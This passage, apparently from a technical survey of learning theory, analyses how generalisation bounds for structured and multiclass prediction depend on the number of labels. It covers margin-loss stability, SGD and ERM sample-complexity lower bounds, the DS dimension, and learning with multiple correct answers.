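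The usual task loss for tagging is the Hamming loss, the share of tags that are wrong. In the example, the closest rival treats "bark" as a noun and scores 4.8. It has one wrong tag out of three and trails the correct tagging by 0.2, so with ρ = 1 the margin loss is 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13. The Hamming loss is a sum over words, so a program can add it to the local scores and find the largest term of the margin loss with the same search. The theorems of Mustafa and colleagues also allow other bounded task losses, such as an edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

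With linear scores, each factor has its own feature vector Ψ_f(x, y_f), and Ψ(x,y) is their sum. In the stability theorems, κ is the largest norm of that sum, not of a single factor's vector.

### Stability of the predictions instead of the training

London, Huang and Getoor (2016), in *Stability and Generalization in Structured Prediction*, call a loss stable if changing one position of an example (one word and its tag), with the predictor fixed, changes the loss by at most a fixed amount. Changing one position can affect the predicted tags of other words because the predictor chooses all the tags together. This differs from the stability of a training method. They point out that a stable method can return a predictor whose loss is unstable in their sense, and an unstable method can return one whose loss is stable.

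They wanted to explain why a structured predictor can learn from a few large examples, or even one. If the same weights apply at every position, a long text contains many small examples of how to tag a word. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds therefore shrink as the number of examples times the size of each grows, whereas most earlier bounds shrink only as the number of examples grows.

In a text of l words where only neighbours interact, changing one position alters the loss by at most 9/l, provided the weights and the feature vector of each word have norm at most 1. The words must also depend only weakly on one another. London and colleagues measure this dependence with a number that is 1 when all positions are independent and l when the first position determines the rest. This number is at most 2 if a word's influence on everything k or more words away is below 0.6/k².

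Suppose a model has two tags, such as "part of a name" and "not part of a name", and ten features per word, which gives it 100 weights. With a dependence of 2 and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.34 for a single text of ten million words, and the same for a thousand texts of ten thousand words. The bound includes the number of weights but not the number of possible sequences. With 45 tags, the model has about 41,000 weights and the bound is 6.8, which is too large to be useful because the loss is at most 1.

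The earlier *Structure Regularization for Structured Prediction* (2014) did analyse the stability of training, bounding the effect of one training example on a structured predictor with a squared-norm penalty. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of examples and to the square of the strength of a second penalty, which favours simpler structures in the training data.

### Regularised risk minimisation

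Mustafa and colleagues start from the general stability proof. As before, w and w′ are the minimisers for two datasets that differ in one example, z in the first and z′ in the second. They use strong convexity only at w′, which leaves

(λ/2)‖w − w′‖² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(w,z′) − ℓ(w′,z′)] + (1/n)[ℓ(w′,z) − ℓ(w,z)].

The labels come in after this point:

1. By the 2/ρ property of the margin loss, each bracket is at most (2/ρ) · max_y |(w − w′)·Ψ(x,y)|, where x is the input of z′ or of z.
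2. For every label y, |(w − w′)·Ψ(x,y)| ≤ κ‖w − w′‖. The maximum over y therefore obeys the same limit.
3. Together, (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² ≤ (4κ/(nρ))‖w − w′‖, and so ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 8κ/(nρλ).
4. Steps 1 and 2 apply again at any test point, so the loss there changes by at most 2κ/ρ times the weight change:

ε ≤ 16κ²/(nρ²λ).

The label set enters only through the maximum over y, in step 1 and again at the test point. For the 20-word sentence, this maximum is over 10^33 numbers, but if the weights move by 0.01 and κ = 1, none of them exceeds 0.01, however many there are. The class-wide proof needed a logarithm of K here because it had to approximate the scores of every label for every weight vector in the class. The stability proof compares only two weight vectors, and a single inequality covers all the labels.

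Mustafa and colleagues write that the Euclidean version of the Lipschitz property would have brought back a factor of at least the square root of the number of labels. This is true of the general argument when labels share weights. If 10^33 sequences share a feature whose weight changes by 0.01, their scores together move by a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √(10^33), about 3 × 10^14. The ℓ∞ property is therefore essential for sequences and trees, but not for ordinary classification with one weight vector per class. There, the score of class y changes by (w_y − w′_y)·x, and the squares of these changes sum to at most κ²‖w − w′‖² for any number of classes.

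The printed lemma gives the stability as 16κ²/(nρ²), without λ. This must be a misprint, since the proof in the appendix has λ in the denominator. Without λ, ε would be 0.000016 for the running values no matter how weak the penalty. No such bound can hold, because minimizing a convex Lipschitz loss without a penalty can be completely unstable.

The constant is also twice as large as necessary. Using strong convexity at both minimisers halves the bound on the weight change and gives ε ≤ 8κ²/(nρ²λ), which matches the general theorem with G = 2κ/ρ.

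The swap argument and the cost of the penalty then give the excess risk. With the printed constant,

E R(w) − R(w*) ≤ 16κ²/(nρ²λ) + (λ/2)‖w*‖²,

where w* is the predictor with the lowest population risk. The best choice is λ = 4√2·κ/(ρ√n·‖w*‖), and the bound becomes

4√2·κ‖w*‖/(ρ√n).

For κ = ρ = 1, a norm of 10 and a million examples, λ is 0.00057 and the bound is 0.057. The smaller stability constant lowers the bound to 0.04. Both bounds are the same whether the label set contains ten digits or 10^33 tag sequences.

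The proof works for any fixed reference predictor, not only w*, which matters because w* may have very large weights. If its norm is 1,000, the bound is 5.7. If a predictor of norm 10 has a risk only 0.01 higher than that of w*, comparing with it instead and setting λ to match its norm shows that the trained predictor's risk is within 0.067 of the risk of w*.

The stability bound also does not change when each factor covers more words, unless κ changes. With 45 tags, letting each factor cover four neighbouring words instead of two multiplies the bound of Cortes and colleagues by 45 and the class-wide bound of Mustafa and colleagues by about 1.4.

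### The cap on the loss

These proofs require a convex loss, but Mustafa and colleagues cap the margin loss at M, the largest possible task loss, and the cap breaks convexity. They argue that a maximum of convex functions is convex, which covers the maximum over labels but not the cap.

With the capped loss, the stability lemma is false, not merely unproven. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and a single weight w, and that for every input the feature of A is 1 and the feature of B is −1. The score of A minus the score of B is then 2w. Before the cap is applied, an example with label A has loss max(0, 1 − 2w) and an example with label B has loss max(0, 1 + 2w). Let λ = 0.0004, and suppose that 500,001 of 1,000,001 examples have label A and that one of these labels is then changed to B.

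| Training loss | w before | w after | Loss at a new example with label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Uncapped | 0.005 | −0.005 | rises from 0.99 to 1.01 |

With the cap, moving w from 0 towards 0.5 lowers the loss on the A examples and leaves the loss on the B examples unchanged, because it is already at the cap. The objective therefore has one minimum at 0.5 and another at −0.5, and a single example determines which is lower. The lemma, with λ restored, gives a bound of 0.04 on the change, but the actual change is 1. Without the cap, the change is 0.02, which exactly matches the smaller constant 8κ²/(nρ²λ), so the constant cannot be improved in general.

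The example shows that the published proof of the excess-risk theorem fails. It does not refute the theorem itself, since both capped solutions are about as good as possible on coin-flip data.

A simple repair is to train on the uncapped loss and to use the cap only for measuring. For any two numbers a and b,

|min(M, a) − min(M, b)| ≤ |a − b|,

so a change in one training example alters the capped loss at a test point by no more than it alters the uncapped loss. The training objective is convex again, and the algorithm has the same ε for both losses. By the swap argument, the expected capped risk exceeds the expected capped training loss by at most ε, which is 0.02 at λ = 0.0004.

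The capped risk is also at most the uncapped risk, so in expectation it exceeds the *uncapped* risk of any reference predictor of norm 10 by at most 0.04. This is weaker than the published theorem, which has the capped loss on both sides. Suppose the reference is right by a wide margin on 99% of inputs, and on the rest a wrong label beats the right one by 20, the maximum for a predictor of norm 10. Its capped risk is 0.01, but its uncapped risk is 0.21, because each bad input has a loss of 21. The repaired guarantee is then 0.25, while the published one would be 0.05. This difference can be large with mislabelled data, and removing it would require a proof that does not rely on convexity.

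Cortes and colleagues, whose capped loss Mustafa and colleagues adopted, had already kept the two losses separate. They state their bounds with the capped loss and discuss convex upper bounds on it for training. The uncapped losses of max-margin Markov networks and StructSVM, they show, are such upper bounds. Max-margin Markov networks use the margin loss as defined here. StructSVM multiplies the task loss by one minus the lead. Because the Hamming loss is at most 1, G = 2κ/ρ and the resulting stability bound also hold for StructSVM.

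London and colleagues train on the uncapped loss but analyse a ramp loss. The ramp loss subtracts the highest score of any label, rather than the score of the right label as the training loss does, so it stays between 0 and 1. When the predictor outputs the highest-scoring label, the ramp loss is at least the Hamming loss and at most the training loss, so a bound on the average ramp loss over new data limits the share of wrong tags.

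Training on the capped loss would be a poor idea even without the theory. In ordinary classification, the capped loss is flat wherever a wrong label scores higher than the right one, so its gradient is zero there and misclassified examples would contribute nothing to SGD updates.

### Stochastic gradient descent with n² steps

Mustafa and colleagues' theorem for SGD also requires the uncapped loss. The proof again tracks the distance δ_t between two runs with the same random draws. Because the loss has kinks, a step on an example the runs share can increase δ_t² by up to 4η²G², where G = 2κ/ρ. A step on the example that differs can increase δ_t by up to 2ηG.

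Squaring δ + 2ηG produces a term 4ηGδ, which does not fit into a recursion for δ². To remove it, the proof uses the inequality (a + b)² ≤ (1 + r)a² + (1 + 1/r)b², which holds for every r > 0. Averaging over the two kinds of step gives

E δ²_{t+1} ≤ (1 + r/n) E δ²_t + 4η²G²(1 + 1/(rn)).

A small r slows the growth of the distance that has already built up, but it makes the newly added term larger. The proof sets r = n/t for a run of t steps. Over the whole run the first factor then compounds to at most (1 + 1/t)^t, which is below e ≈ 2.72, and 1/(rn) becomes t/n². The result is

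E δ_t² ≤ 4e·G²η²t(1 + t/n²).

Taking the square root and multiplying by G gives, for T steps,

ε ≤ 2√e·G²η(√T + T/n).

This has the same form as the bound for general convex losses with kinks that Bassily and colleagues had published in 2020, with slightly different constants. Adding the bound on the training loss, the excess risk of the averaged weights is at most

2√e·G²η(√T + T/n) + B²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

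Because of the extra term for kinks, Mustafa and colleagues choose T of order n² and η of order T^{−3/4}, which is n^{−3/2}. The excess risk is then of order 1/√n, as for regularised risk minimisation, and the bound again does not contain K.

For a million examples, n² steps are a million passes over the data. The best step size is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, and the bound is 0.073. Training longer lowers the bound further, but not below 0.051.

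### Which label-free bound came first

Mustafa and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, these are "the first label-size free generalization bounds." But Zhang's 2004 bound for the margin loss is of the same kind, since it also concerns regularised risk minimisation and holds in expectation.

Zhang's bound is also tighter, 0.028 instead of 0.057 for the running values. Zhang counts every wrong label as equally bad, whereas Mustafa and colleagues allow any bounded task loss. Zhang's proof extends easily to such losses. Replacing the constant margin with a task loss for each wrong label still leaves the gradient a weighted sum of feature differences, with total weight at most 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

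Some earlier guarantees for methods that train by small steps also do not depend on the number of candidate outputs. These include Collins's bounds for the perceptron and the online-to-batch bound for one pass of SGD. *(Approximate) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007) proposed online and batch subgradient methods for a regularised margin objective and analysed their generalisation.

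Cortes and colleagues similarly claimed in 2016 to have the first guarantee for infinitely many classes. Unlike Zhang's and Collins's bounds, theirs holds for every predictor in a hypothesis class at once. Bounds of this kind still depended on the size of the label set in 2021. In *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Structured Prediction*, Li and Liu (2021) also reduced this dependence from a square root to a logarithm, for both Lipschitz and smooth losses.

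The stability half of the 2021 paper is therefore less new than its authors believed. Given G = 2κ/ρ, the theorem for regularised risk minimisation follows from the general stability theorem, and the one for SGD follows from Bassily and colleagues' result. Its contribution was to state both theorems for factor graphs and arbitrary bounded task losses, alongside a class-wide bound for the same predictors that still contains the logarithm.

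## Why minimising training error alone needs more data as labels multiply, 2009 to 2026

The class-wide bound of Mustafa and colleagues contains ln K, but their stability bounds do not. No proof can remove the logarithm from the class-wide bound in general, so stability's advantage is more than a matter of technique. With too few examples, some predictors have zero training loss and a large population risk, and the number of examples needed to rule them out grows with K. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns any predictor in the class with the lowest training loss, may return one of them.

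A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets close to the best predictor in the class whatever the distribution. In two-label classification with 0-1 loss, every learnable problem has uniform convergence, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises training error, learns it too.

### A convex problem that ERM cannot solve

*Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) showed that minimising training error alone can fail on a convex problem however much data there is. In its main construction, each training example is a random set of coordinates that includes each coordinate independently with probability 1/2. The loss of a weight vector w, whose norm is at most 1, is the length of the part of w that lies in those coordinates. The best choice is w = 0, which always has zero loss. But if none of the n training examples includes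 coordinate 7, the unit vector along coordinate 7 also has zero training loss, and its expected loss on new data is 1/2. With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate is missing from every training example however large n is.

The loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, so the earlier theorems apply. One pass of SGD learns the problem by online-to-batch conversion, and regularised risk minimisation (RRM) learns it by stability. Both have an excess risk of order 1/√n.

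An ERM algorithm might return w = 0. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a small term that pulls every weight slightly towards 1 and is at most 0.01 at w = 0. The training loss then has a single minimiser, whose risk is at least 1/2 for every n, while w = 0 has risk at most 0.01.

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the original loss makes the minimiser reliable, but it does not restore uniform convergence. A vector of length t along a coordinate missing from the training data has a penalised training loss of λt²/2 and a penalised risk of t/2 + λt²/2. The gap is t/2 for every n, and it persists arbitrarily close to the optimum. Because of this gap, with λ = 0.0004, a vector whose penalised training loss is only 0.000001 above the minimum can have a risk 0.035 above the best. The square-root dependence on the optimisation error in the earlier bound for inexact training is therefore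 unavoidable in general.

A limit on the norm can't replace the penalty, although textbooks often treat the two as interchangeable. In the full version of the problem, the loss is the distance from w to a centre, measured in the random coordinates. If the centre is always 0, ERM succeeds only when the norm limit shrinks to 0 as n grows, but if the centre is always a particular unit vector, the limit must approach 1. No limit chosen in advance works for both cases, while a penalty with λ of order 1/√n does.

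### Stability as the exact condition for learning

In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* (2009), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed that stability, rather than uniform convergence, determines which problems are learnable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed the result in 2010. A problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some stable rule nearly minimises the training loss. A rule is stable in this sense if replacing one of the n training examples changes the loss at any point by an amount that, averaged over the choice of example to replace, goes to zero as n grows. This condition is weaker than uniform stability, which limits the change for each replaced example separately.

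Like RRM, such a rule learns because its training loss is close to the minimum and, by the swap argument, its expected risk exceeds its expected training loss by at most the stability.

The converse requires building a stable near-minimiser from any algorithm that learns. The construction is short if the rule may make random choices. For example, with losses between 0 and 1 and a million examples, the rule runs the given algorithm on 100 examples chosen at random.

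1. The rule is stable. A replaced example is among the chosen 100 with probability 0.0001, so the expected loss at any point changes by at most 0.0001.
2. The rule nearly minimises the training loss. Treat the million examples as a distribution in their own right, with equal probability on each. The "population risk" under this distribution is the training loss. Choosing 100 different examples is almost the same as making 100 independent draws from it, because independent draws contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. The algorithm learns every distribution, including this one, so its average loss on the million examples is close to the lowest possible.
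3. As n grows, let the number of chosen examples grow like the cube root of n. Both errors then go to zero.

*Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) states the theorem in this randomised form. The construction discards almost all the data, so the equivalence shows whether learning is possible but not how many examples it takes. The equivalence also guarantees only that at least one stable near-minimiser exists. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) points out that in ordinary two-label classification and regression, learnability makes every near-minimiser stable.

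### Sample sizes that grow with the number of weights

The 2009 construction makes ERM fail only when the number of weights is exponential in the number of examples, so it shows that ERM needs at least about log d examples for d weights. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) raised this lower bound to one proportional to d.

The improvement is possible because a space of d dimensions has room for 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are all at most 1/2. Each training example is a random half V of these vectors, and the loss is the larger of 1/2 and the greatest dot product of w with a vector in V. With at most d/6 examples, there is a better than even chance that some vector v appears in none of them. Setting w = v then gives a training loss of 1/2, the lowest possible, but an expected loss of 3/4 on a new example.

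Feldman also proved the linear growth for smooth losses, with a smaller excess risk of 1/128. An ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, does not prevent this growth, but the squared-norm penalty does because it is strongly convex.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a matching upper bound. Up to logarithms, d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM to have an excess risk of order ε. In this section, ε is the target excess risk, not the stability. Uniform convergence needs d/ε² examples. For a linear classifier with 100 features and 100,000 classes, d is 10 million. With a 1-Lipschitz loss, a norm limit of 1 and ε = 0.01, SGD needs 10,000 examples, ERM at worst a billion, and uniform convergence 100 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

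These are worst cases over all convex losses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that such failures matter much for supervised learning, because a convex prediction loss usually depends on the weights through a single score w·x, and uniform convergence holds for such losses. But with K labels, the loss depends on K scores.

### A random half of the labels

The same failure can occur with the margin loss itself. Suppose the right label always has the feature vector e₀, a unit vector, and each wrong label j has its own unit vector e_j at right angles to all the others. For every input, a random half of the wrong labels are active. Wrong label j has the feature vector e_j when it is active and the zero vector when it is not. Let the task loss be 1 for every wrong label and ρ = 1/√2.

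The predictor w = e₀/√2 always has zero loss. It scores the right label 1/√2 and every wrong label 0, so the lead equals the margin. The predictor w = (e₀ + e_j)/√2, which has norm 1, also has zero loss when j is inactive, but when j is active, j ties with the right label and the loss is 1.

| Predictor | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| e₀/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| (e₀ + e_j)/√2, j never active in training | 0 | 1/2 |
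| (e₀ + e_j)/√2, j active in half the training examples | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any given wrong label is inactive in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). With 3·2^n wrong labels, the probability that every one is active at least once is at most e^(−3), so with probability at least 95% some wrong label j is never active. This happens with 15 examples for K = 100,000 and with 297 for K = 10^90. With ρ = 0.6, the predictor w = 0.6e₀ + 0.8e_j then has zero training loss but gives the wrong answer on half of all new inputs.

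The example also answers the question that Mustafa and colleagues left open, at least for general feature maps. When n is much larger than ln K, every label is active at least once, but the least active label is active in only about 1/2 − √(ln K/(2n)) of the training examples. The predictor built on that label has a training loss √(ln K/(2n)) below its risk. With a million examples, this gap is 0.0024 for 100,000 labels and 0.010 for 10^90. Every valid class-wide bound must be at least this large, so none can avoid the square root of ln K. The bound of 265 is still far above this minimum because of its constants and other logarithms.

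RRM and SGD avoid this problem. In practically every training example, some wrong label is inactive and scores 0, so the correct label's lead can't exceed the weight on e₀. Putting positive or negative weight on any e_j therefore raises the penalty without lowering the training loss. For every λ up to 2, RRM returns exactly e₀/√2. SGD started at zero only adds positive multiples of the vector obtained by subtracting a wrong label's feature vector from e₀, so no e_j gets a positive weight. Once the weight on e₀ reaches 1/√2, which takes 100 steps with η = 0.005, the loss is zero on every possible input.

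The general stability theorem also proves part of this without using the details. Here G is 2√2 and the perfect predictor has norm B = 1/√2, so the bound 2GB/√n is 4/√n. With 297 examples and 10^90 labels, the bound is 0.23, while ERM can have a loss of 1/2. With 15 examples, the bound is 1.03, which is too large to guarantee anything.

ERM does not need many more examples in this problem. After every wrong label has been active at least once, any weights with zero training loss have zero loss on all inputs. That takes about 22 examples for 100,000 labels and 304 for 10^90. The problem can also be built for 10^90 labels with about 1,800 shared weights, rather than 10^90, if Feldman's nearly orthogonal vectors replace the e_j and ρ is halved.

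### When the reference weights are not zero

The random-half example relies on a feature map that switches labels on and off from one input to the next. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, studied the simpler case where the K scores are the entries of Wx, with one row of W per output. The loss is a fixed Lipschitz function of the scores, and W lies within distance B of a reference matrix W₀. In practice W₀ would be the weights at the start of training, which are rarely zero.

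For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant L, SGD started at any W₀ has an expected excess risk of at most BL/√n for any number of outputs, because the online-to-batch argument uses only the distance from the starting point to the reference predictor. The stability proof for RRM also works if the penalty is (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖².

Class-wide guarantees depend on W₀ much more. With a single output, W₀ only adds a fixed number to each score and does no harm. With many outputs, the vector W₀x can identify the input, and the loss can then treat each input differently. A simplified version of their construction has m inputs and m + 2^m outputs:

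1. W₀ sends input i to the value 0.71 at output i and 0 elsewhere.
2. The remaining 2^m outputs correspond to the subsets of the m inputs. For any subset Y, a change to W of norm 1 adds 0.71 at the output for Y, whichever input comes in.
3. The loss is the largest sum of two scores, one at an input's output and one at the output of a subset containing that input, or 0.71 if that is larger. It is convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions and a constant.
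4. With the change for Y in place, the loss is 1.41 on inputs in Y and 0.71, the minimum, on all others.

If Y is the set of inputs missing from the training data, the training loss is as low as possible and the loss on every unseen input is twice as high. The construction works for m = 16 with 100,000 outputs, so the number of examples ERM needs again grows at least like log K. Its loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score, as the margin loss does with ρ = 1.

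For W₀ = 0, Magen and Shamir proved a class-wide guarantee that does not depend on K for any fixed Lipschitz loss, convex or not. A matrix of norm B is within ε of a matrix of rank B²/ε², so only that many directions matter. The number of examples required is exponential in (LB/ε)², up to logarithms in the exponent, and this is unavoidable without convexity. For L = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, which gives a bound of about 10^43 examples, too many to be of practical use.

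### From log K to K

Schliserman and Koren (2024), in *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, showed that the number of examples ERM needs can grow much faster than log K. They assume a loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the score vector with respect to the Euclidean norm, and they allow a non-zero W₀. For every K and n, they construct a problem in which, with constant probability, some ERM has an excess risk of order √(K/n), up to logarithms. ERM therefore needs about K/ε² examples in the worst case. Maurer's contraction inequality gives an upper bound of the same order, so the √K factor in that bound is necessary for this family of losses, up to logarithms.

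The proof uses Feldman's nearly orthogonal vectors to encode all 2^m subsets with about m outputs instead of 2^m. It gets the dependence on ε by adding about 1/ε² more input features, each with its own encoded subset. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100,000 outputs, unit norms and ε = 0.1, ERM may need about 10 million examples, while SGD needs 100.

The amount of data needed grows less with the number of labels K for the margin loss and cross-entropy than for the loss in the construction, because they are ℓ∞-Lipschitz with a constant that does not depend on K. The loss in the construction depends on nearly orthogonal vectors with about K entries of size 1/√K, so changing every score by Δ can change the loss by about √K·Δ, or 316Δ for 100,000 outputs.

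| Convex loss | Examples ERM may need | Examples SGD needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz in the Euclidean length of the scores | about K/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Lipschitz in the largest change of any score | at least order log K, at most order (log K)/ε² up to other logarithms | 1/ε² |

Schliserman and Koren also answered the objection that the 2009 examples are not prediction problems. They convert any convex problem with d weights into a linear prediction problem whose number of outputs is proportional to d. An algorithm that solves the converted problem to within ε also solves the original to within order ε + 1/√n.

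*Generalization Analysis for Multi-Label Learning* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) studies tasks where several labels can apply to one input, such as "beach" and "dog" for the same photograph. For losses that are Lipschitz in the Euclidean length, it gives a class-wide bound that contains the number of labels only inside logarithms, which appears to contradict the K/ε² result. Schliserman and Koren report, from a personal communication, that this bound holds only under an additional smoothness assumption, which a journal version was to include. Their lower bound shows that some extra condition is necessary, but it is not known whether smoothness is the right one.

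### Training-error minimisers with different sample needs

ERM can also fail with the 0-1 loss, where there are no margins or norms and a class is just a set of rules. Whether it does depends on which minimiser it picks. Suppose there are N inputs and, for every subset T of them, one predictor that answers "T" on the inputs in T and "none" on the others. The label set then contains the name of every non-empty subset, about 2^N labels in all.

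If any training example has a label other than "none", that label names the subset T and so identifies the predictor. If every label in the sample is "none", a good ERM always answers "none". If that answer is wrong on more than 1% of new inputs, the chance of having seen no such input in 460 examples is below 1%, so 460 examples are enough for any number of inputs N. A bad ERM chooses T to be all the inputs it has not seen, which also fits the data perfectly. If the truth is always "none" and the inputs are equally likely, it errs on every unseen input and needs about 4.6N examples to reach a 1% error rate. For a million inputs, that is 4.6 million examples instead of 460.

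Uniform convergence fails for this class when N is infinite, yet the class is easy to learn. Its Natarajan dimension is 1, because a single informative label determines the predictor. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz found in 2014 that some learnable classes cannot be learned by any algorithm that must return a predictor from the class, as *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* recounts.

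### The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension

With finitely many labels, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. This fails with infinitely many labels, where Brukhim and colleagues constructed classes of Natarajan dimension 1 in 2022 that no algorithm can learn. For any number of labels, a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension, introduced by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz in 2014, is finite. The DS dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite, nonempty set of label patterns such that, for every pattern in the set and every input, another pattern in the set differs from it at that input only.

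With two inputs and three labels, the six patterns 11, 12, 22, 23, 33 and 31 have DS dimension 2, because each can become another pattern in the list by changing its label at either input alone. Their Natarajan dimension is only 1, because dimension 2 would require all four combinations of two labels at each input. If the true pattern is drawn uniformly at random from the six, seeing one of its labels leaves two equally likely candidates for the other, so any algorithm will predict the unseen label wrongly at least half the time.

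A leave-one-out argument gives an algorithm whose error depends only on the DS dimension. The one-inclusion predictor takes n labelled examples and one new input, and works as follows when some predictor in the class is perfect:

1. List every label pattern that the class can produce on the n + 1 inputs.
2. For each input, group together the patterns that agree everywhere else. Choose one winner in each group, without using the training labels.
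3. The n known labels select one group for the new input. Predict the label that the winner of this group gives it.

Suppose we leave out each of the n + 1 inputs in turn. The predictor errs exactly when the true pattern is not the winner of its group, so it errs once for each group in which the true pattern loses. If no pattern loses more than D times, the expected error on a new input is at most D/(n + 1), by the same reasoning as for the perceptron. The patterns in the six-pattern example form a cycle, and choosing winners in one direction around it makes each pattern lose exactly once.

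Uniform stability does not help here, because with the 0-1 loss it is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic algorithm. The leave-one-out count, like a stability argument, bounds the error of one particular algorithm without a guarantee for the other hypotheses in the class.

### The optimal sample size, 2025 and 2026

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that winners can always be chosen so that no pattern loses more than a constant times the DS dimension. They could prove this only with an extra factor of the logarithm of the number of labels. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved the conjecture with constant 1. The proof starts from a result in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026), which concerns functions on a finite set of N patterns, with the labels written as numbers. Every such function is a combination of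 products of powers of the labels, where each product involves at most DS of the inputs. The rest is counting:

1. The functions on N patterns form a space of dimension N, so we can choose N of these products as a basis.
2. Fix an input. A product that does not involve this input has the same value on all the patterns in a group. The functions with this property form a space whose dimension is the number of groups, g. At most g of the basis products can therefore leave the input out, and at least N − g involve it.
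3. Each group has one winner, so N − g is also the number of patterns that lose at this input.
4. Add up over all inputs. Each product involves at most DS inputs, so the total number of losses is at most DS × N, and the average pattern loses at most DS times.

The same count holds for every subset of the patterns, so winners can be chosen so that no pattern loses more than DS times. The expected error is then at most DS/(n + 1). Pabbaraju also gives a version that holds with probability 1 − δ. When some predictor in the class is perfect, about (DS + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The best earlier bounds in terms of the DS dimension had DS^1.5 in place of DS, which is ten times as many examples when DS is 100.

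The Natarajan dimension matters again when no predictor is perfect. In November 2025, *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* proved an upper bound of about Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε examples. Pabbaraju's theorem reduces the second term to DS/ε, which is optimal up to logarithms. With Nat = 10 and DS = 1,000, the two terms are then equal at ε = 0.01, and the Natarajan term is larger for smaller ε.

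The algorithm first learns a short list of candidate labels for each input, then picks one from the list. The list must contain the best predictor's answer whenever that answer is right. Containing the right label as often as possible is not enough. Suppose the right label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise random among 1 to K, where K is large, and each predictor in the class gives one fixed answer for all inputs. The list 1 to K contains the right label two thirds of the time, but any choice from it is almost always wrong, while the constant answer 0 is right a third of the time.

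None of these sample sizes contains K, and they hold for infinite label sets. But the dimensions they depend on can grow with K. For linear predictors with one weight vector per class, 100 features and 100,000 labels, the Natarajan dimension is about 10 million, and the DS dimension is at least as large. The theorems therefore don't replace the norm-based guarantees of RRM and SGD.

### Several right answers

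In translation or theorem proving, an input has many correct outputs, but the training data usually shows only one. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues studied this case in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (November 2026), allowing at most ℓ correct labels per input. They found that learning from one correct answer per input can be much harder than learning from all of them.

One example has three labels. Under most predictors in the class, label 1 is always correct, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under one special predictor, 2 and 3 are both always correct and 1 never is. The full set of correct labels for a single input shows which case holds, and a constant answer is then always right. But if the demonstrations never include label 1, the data can be a random-looking sequence of 2s and 3s in both cases. Answering 1 fails in the special case, and answering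 2 or 3 on a new input fails half the time in the other. Any algorithm therefore has error of at least 1/3 in one of the two cases, however many examples it has.

Even for classes that can be learned from demonstrations, the number of examples needed may grow like 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the target error and ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers per input, compared with about 1/ε for complete answer sets. With two correct answers per input and a target error of 1%, that is 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. For infinite label sets and ℓ of at least 2, the natural extension of the DS dimension does not determine which classes are learnable, even from complete answer sets, but Hanneke and colleagues define another dimension that does. They also prove that if the number of correct answers has no common limit, no dimension that depends only on finite parts of the class can determine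 whether it is learnable.

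## How the number of labels returns through losses and norms, 2004 to 2026

The stability bound on the excess risk, 2GB/√n, depends on the number of labels K only through G, the steepest slope of the loss, and B, the norm of the reference predictor. Either can grow with K. For one well-known loss, G is about K. With one weight vector per class, B must be at least about √K for every label to be able to win by a margin of 1.

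### Slopes for separate and shared weights

The loss depends on the weights only through the K scores. Let g be the vector of its K slopes, one for each score. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

Σ_y g_y Ψ(x,y).

With one weight vector per class, the gradient has one block per label, and block y is g_y·x. The gradient's norm is therefore √(Σ g_y²)·‖x‖, and G is κ times the largest Euclidean norm of g. If the loss is ℓ2-Lipschitz with constant L, the norm of g is at most L, so G ≤ κL for any number of classes. This bound covers the losses for which Schliserman and Koren showed that ERM may need a number of examples proportional to K.

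With shared weights, the feature vectors of different labels can point in the same direction, so their terms in the gradient can add up without cancelling. The only general bound on the gradient's norm is therefore κ Σ|g_y|. The sum Σ|g_y| is at most τ exactly when the loss is ℓ∞-Lipschitz with constant τ, and it can be as large as √K times the Euclidean norm of g.

As in the tagging case, changing the weight of one shared feature can move every score at once. When many labels share few weights, some weight change always has a similar effect. Given K feature vectors of norm κ in d dimensions, some weight change of size δ moves the score vector by a Euclidean distance of at least δκ√(K/d). With K = 10^90 sentences and d = 10^6 word-pair weights, √(K/d) is 10^42. The ℓ2 property alone is therefore not enough in general for sentences and trees.

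### Losses that add up over the labels

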